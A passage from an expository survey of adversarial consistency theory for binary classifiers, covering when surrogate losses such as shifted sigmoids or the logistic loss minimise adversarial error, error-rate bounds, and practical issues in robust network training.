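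From this they derived that, for every data distribution, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk of a 0/1-like loss equals the lowest adversarial error:

- The surrogate risk can get that low because a classifier with nearly the lowest adversarial error can be given scores so large that φ is almost exactly 0 or 1.
- It cannot get lower because, on any fixed perturbed distribution, the surrogate risk is at least the lowest error rate on that distribution. On an optimal attack, that rate equals the lowest adversarial error.

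In the earlier example where 60% of all labels were +1, the lowest adversarial error was 40%. The lowest adversarial risk is also 0.40 for the sigmoid loss, but it is 0.67 for the logistic loss. The same argument shows that a perturbed distribution is an optimal attack for a 0/1-like loss if and only if it is optimal for the 0/1 loss.

The result closest to consistency is that if a sequence of classifiers drives the adversarial surrogate risk of a 0/1-like loss to its minimum, its error rate on any optimal attack tends to the lowest adversarial error. The surrogate risk on the attack cannot exceed the adversarial surrogate risk, and both have the same minimum, so the sequence also minimises the surrogate risk on the attack. Ordinary consistency then implies that its error rate on the attack tends to the minimum.

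This falls short of adversarial consistency because an optimal attack is fixed in advance, whereas a real adversary can respond to each f_n. When all the data lie at x and half of the labels are +1, no classifier can have an error rate below 1/2. Leaving every input in place is therefore an optimal attack. Under that attack f_n errs half the time, which is optimal, but an adversary who responds to f_n makes it err every time.

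The unshifted sigmoid is a 0/1-like loss, so the result also covers a loss that the same paper proves inconsistent. A proof of consistency would therefore have to use the shift, which the arguments for 0/1-like losses don't do. Meunier and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected the shift to force the scores towards plus or minus infinity throughout the ε-neighbourhood of the data, where the surrogate risk and the adversarial error coincide. They wrote that they "did not succeed in showing the appropriate result" and left it for further work. Frank and Niles-Weed describe the open claim, that shifted odd losses are adversarially consistent, as Meunier and colleagues' conjecture.

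## 2023 to 2026: the conjecture proved, and what it means for training robust models

Frank and Niles-Weed proved the conjecture in 2023. Their theorem covers every loss φ that is continuous and non-negative, never increases, and tends to 0 as the score grows. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

inf [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2 < φ(0),

where the infimum runs over all scores α. In other words, a score of 0 must not be optimal at an input where both labels are equally likely. Meunier and colleagues had shown that calibration requires this condition, and it turns out to be enough for consistency as well. Every shifted odd loss satisfies it (after subtracting a constant, if necessary, so that the loss tends to 0), and so does the ρ-margin loss. For convex losses and the unshifted sigmoid, the two sides are equal.

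For losses of this kind, calibration and consistency over all measurable classifiers are therefore equivalent, as they are without an adversary. A calibrated loss satisfies the inequality, a loss that satisfies the inequality is consistent, and a consistent loss is calibrated.

The negative results that Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2021 still stand, because they concern either linear classifiers or convex losses.

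### How the proof works

The proof starts from minimax duality. Meunier and colleagues had shown for 0/1-like losses that if an optimal attack is fixed before the classifier is chosen, the lowest surrogate risk any classifier can reach on the attacked data equals the lowest adversarial surrogate risk. Frank and Niles-Weed use the same result for every loss in the theorem. Once the attack is fixed, the risk on the attacked data is an ordinary surrogate risk, so it splits into pointwise risks again.

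Now take any sequence of classifiers g_n whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum. As in the 2022 argument, the surrogate risk of g_n on the attacked data then tends to the same minimum. Two conditions follow:

- in the limit, g_n minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data;
- in the limit, the fixed attack raises the surrogate loss of g_n as much as an attack designed for g_n would.

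Frank and Niles-Weed call this approximate complementary slackness, after a similar pair of conditions in convex optimisation. They also show that if both conditions hold with the 0/1 loss in place of φ, then g_n minimises the adversarial error. The remaining step is to derive the conditions for the 0/1 loss from those for φ.

Ordinary consistency is enough for the first condition, and Meunier and colleagues had proved this much in 2022. The second condition is harder because the 0/1 loss jumps at a score of 0. The functions f_n that show convex losses are not consistent in the adversarial setting satisfy the condition for φ, which takes nearly the same value at 1/n and −1/n, but not for the 0/1 loss.

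The inequality rules out such sequences by keeping the pointwise risk of scores near 0 above the minimum. If α lies between −c and c, then φ(α) and φ(−α) are both at least φ(c), so the pointwise risk is at least φ(c) for every η. The lowest pointwise risk is never higher than its value at η = 1/2. If c is chosen so that φ(c) lies between that value and φ(0), every score in the band therefore has a risk above the lowest by at least a fixed amount. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the lowest pointwise risk is at most 0.5 and φ(0.5) is 0.62, so any score between −0.5 and 0.5 has a risk at least 0.12 above the lowest. If the surrogate risk is within 0.001 of its minimum, less than 1% of the attacked data can have scores in that band.

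If an adversary who knows g_n can get an example labelled +1 misclassified, the example's adversarial loss is at least φ(0). By the second condition, the loss at the point where the fixed attack moves this example is almost always nearly as high, and so above φ(c), which means the score there is below c. Scores between −c and c are rare, so the score is nearly always below −c, and the classifier errs at that point too. The same argument works for the label −1. The fixed attack therefore causes nearly every error that an attack designed for g_n would cause, which is the second condition for the 0/1 loss.

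Meunier and colleagues had expected the shift to drive scores towards plus or minus infinity. The proof needs only a fixed distance from 0.

### An earlier claim that failed

This was the pair's second attempt. In a June 2022 preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) claimed that every loss consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent, as long as the data have a density. Convex losses would then fail only on distributions that concentrate data at single points or on other sets of zero volume.

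Their own 2023 counterexample refutes the claim, because data spread evenly over a ball has a density, yet the logistic loss fails on it. The preprint's proof used only the first of the two conditions above. The preprint also argues that the unshifted sigmoid is adversarially consistent because its lowest pointwise risk, min(η, 1 − η), equals that of the ρ-margin loss. The correct condition also depends on φ(0), which is 0.5 for the sigmoid and 1 for the ρ-margin loss.

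One result for the ρ-margin loss survived into the 2023 paper, with a proof that takes only a few lines. The lowest pointwise risk of this loss equals the lowest pointwise error at every η, so by duality the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest adversarial error. The loss is also never smaller than the 0/1 loss, so a classifier's adversarial error is at most its adversarial surrogate risk. Subtracting the common minimum from both gives

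excess adversarial error ≤ excess adversarial ρ-margin risk.

A classifier whose ρ-margin risk is within 0.01 of the minimum thus has an adversarial error within one percentage point of the lowest possible. The inequality also gives a shorter proof that the ρ-margin loss is consistent.

### When convex losses still work

In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Natalie Frank identified the distributions on which convex losses fail, assuming that the data have a density. Whether they fail depends on the distribution's adversarial Bayes classifiers, which have the lowest possible adversarial error.

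Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every way of labeling the points where they disagree still gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. If all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Frank proved that a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent for a given distribution exactly when this uniqueness holds. The same is true of the unshifted sigmoid and any other consistent loss for which a score of 0 is optimal at η = 1/2.

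Two overlapping normal distributions give an example of each case. Half of the data have the label −1 and follow a distribution with mean −1, and the other half have the label +1 and follow one with mean +1. Both distributions have standard deviation 2.

If ε = 0.5, an optimal attack moves every point 0.5 towards the other class, which brings the means to −0.5 and +0.5. The best classifier still predicts +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, with an adversarial error of about 40%. This classifier is unique up to degeneracy, so minimising the logistic loss also minimises the adversarial error.

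If ε = 1, the attack makes the two classes coincide, and no classifier can have an error below 50%. Always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 both reach 50%. These two classifiers are not equivalent, because they disagree everywhere and not every classifier is optimal. For example, a classifier that predicts +1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right has an adversarial error of 84%. Yet if its scores are 1/n and −1/n, its adversarial logistic risk tends to log 2, the lowest possible value, as n grows. The logistic loss is therefore inconsistent for this pair of distributions at ε = 1, and it is also inconsistent at every larger ε.

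In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) gives an equivalent test. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, under some optimal attack, the inputs at which both labels are equally likely (η = 1/2) have probability zero. Such inputs mattered earlier too, but in the original data rather than the attacked data.

Whether the failures of convex losses are "rather atypical", as Frank calls them, depends on how often the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, which is an open question. It is unique at every ε for two bell curves with the same mean and different variances. For another distribution, it is not unique at any positive ε, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is. Frank's method of finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers works only in one dimension, so it cannot show how often uniqueness holds for photographs.

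Choosing the threshold between the two labels after training, instead of fixing it at 0, may also be a simple repair. Frank notes that Justin Li and Matus Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses in 2023 that applies when the threshold can be chosen this way. In the example with ε = 1, a threshold above 1/n turns the bad classifier into one that always predicts −1, which lowers the error from 84% to 50%.

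### How fast the error falls

A consistent surrogate could still require an impractically small surrogate risk before the adversarial error came close to its minimum. Frank's 2025 paper bounds the excess adversarial error in terms of the excess surrogate risk, under three sets of conditions.

The first bound is linear. It applies if, for some optimal attack on the surrogate, η stays at least a distance t from 1/2 on the attacked data, and the lowest pointwise risk at η = 1/2 − t is below φ(0). The excess error is then at most

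2.62/(φ(0) − lowest pointwise risk at 1/2 − t)

times the excess surrogate risk, where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. For an adversarially consistent loss, t can be zero, so the bound holds for all data. For a convex loss, t must be positive, which amounts to Massart's noise condition on the attacked data. The same condition on the original data does not guarantee it.

If the lowest adversarial error is zero, the factor is 1/φ(0). In the remaining cases where a convex loss is consistent, the bound depends on how much of the attacked data has η close to 1/2, and it can be much weaker than linear. The table applies these results to particular losses, where z is the excess surrogate risk.

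| Data | Loss | Bound on excess adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| any | ρ-margin | z |
| any | shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 11.3z |
| lowest adversarial error is zero | logistic | 1.44z |
| η is 1/4 or 3/4 on the attacked data | logistic | 20z |
| the two bell curves, ε below 1 | hinge | of order z^(1/2), up to a logarithmic factor |
| the two bell curves, ε below 1 | logistic | of order z^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor |

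The fourth row fits an example in which the data lie on two intervals, with 25% of labels equal to +1 on the left interval and 75% on the right. In this example, ε is at most half the gap between the intervals, so the adversary gains nothing by moving any point.

In the last row, reducing the excess logistic risk by a factor of 10,000 reduces the bound only by a factor of about 10. The bound also weakens as ε approaches 1, where consistency fails. The bounds are upper limits, so the actual error may fall faster. It is unknown whether they are the best possible, and some of the constants come from the method of proof. For example, the general formula gives a factor of 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss, while the direct argument gives 1.

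### Training neural networks

In the conference version of the 2022 paper, Atif and his four co-authors warned that adversarial training, which usually minimises an inconsistent loss, could leave a large gap between the trained model and the best possible one. They believed that shifted odd losses could avoid this problem, but they ran no experiments.

There appears to be no published test of their suggestion on adversarially trained image networks. The digit experiments by Bao and colleagues used shifted losses only with linear models.

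The closest evidence concerns a different family of losses. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) studied generalisations of cross-entropy, which is the multiclass form of the logistic loss and the standard loss for networks that choose among several labels. For adversarial training, they added a smooth term and a regulariser to these losses. On three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the resulting algorithms were more robust than TRADES, which they describe as the state of the art at the time, and more accurate on unaltered images. This shows that a loss designed to have a theoretical guarantee can compete in practice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, because the new algorithms differ from TRADES in other ways too.

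A consistent loss may also be harder to minimise. Networks already make the training problem non-convex, so giving up a convex φ costs less than it does for linear models. The flat parts of a bounded loss are a more serious obstacle. Gradient descent changes the classifier in proportion to the slope of φ, and the slope of the shifted sigmoid is close to zero for badly misclassified examples. A larger shift τ improves Frank's bound but makes the slope smaller:

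| Loss | Factor in the bound | Slope at margin 0 | Slope at margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 105 | 0.249 | 0.0060 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 11.3 | 0.197 | 0.0025 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 5 | 5.3 | 0.0066 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic | none for general data | 0.5 | 0.993 |

Slopes are given as absolute values. At a margin of −5, the logistic loss is about 400 times as steep as the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1. The ρ-margin loss has the best bound, but it is flat for negative margins, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient, as with the 0/1 loss.

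With two labels, the flat regions of φ need only affect the step that adjusts the classifier, because the search for damaging inputs can follow the margin instead of φ. One could start training with the logistic loss and switch to φ later, but we can't tell from the consistency theorem whether that would reach a low enough surrogate risk.

The guarantee also assumes that the classifier can be any measurable function, but a network of fixed size can represent only some of these functions. In their 2022 preprint, Frank and Niles-Weed bounded the effect of this restriction for the ρ-margin loss. Let δ be the amount by which the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk within a class H exceeds the lowest risk of any function. If a classifier in H has a surrogate risk within z of the best in H, its adversarial error is within z + δ of the best in H. For a large network δ may be small, but nobody can measure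 it directly, because the lowest risk of any function is unknown.

Mao and colleagues approach the same problem through H-consistency bounds, which limit a classifier's excess error within H in terms of its excess surrogate risk and minimisability gaps. The minimisability gap for a loss is the difference between the lowest total risk in H and the average of the lowest pointwise risks. If the gaps for the surrogate and the error do not cancel, some excess error can remain even when the surrogate risk reaches its minimum within H.

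*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) contains bounds of this kind for the adversarial ρ-margin loss, for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. Because of the gaps, a bound can hold for linear models even though, by the 2021 theorem, no such loss is consistent for them. The work also proves that adversarial losses built from a convex φ or the unshifted sigmoid have no useful bound for most classes used in practice.

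The exact condition from 2023 also covers only two labels, and most image tasks have more. Nicolás García Trillos and colleagues have extended some of the minimax theorems to several labels, but there seems to be no equally simple condition for consistency in that setting.

Even a perfect surrogate only leads to the classifier with the lowest adversarial error, which may be less accurate on unaltered inputs than the ordinary Bayes classifier. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bounded the distance between the two classifiers' decision boundaries when the classifier is unrestricted. They assumed, among other things, that one label becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the ordinary boundary. The bound is of order √ε if the ordinary boundary may have corners, and of order ε if it is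 smooth. Morris and Murray had earlier obtained a bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10, constants aside, the bound falls from 0.68 to 0.1 with corners allowed, or to 0.01 for a smooth boundary.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent more than 1.5 times the dimension of the data. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so no dataset of them could be large enough for the theorem to apply at the usual values of ε.
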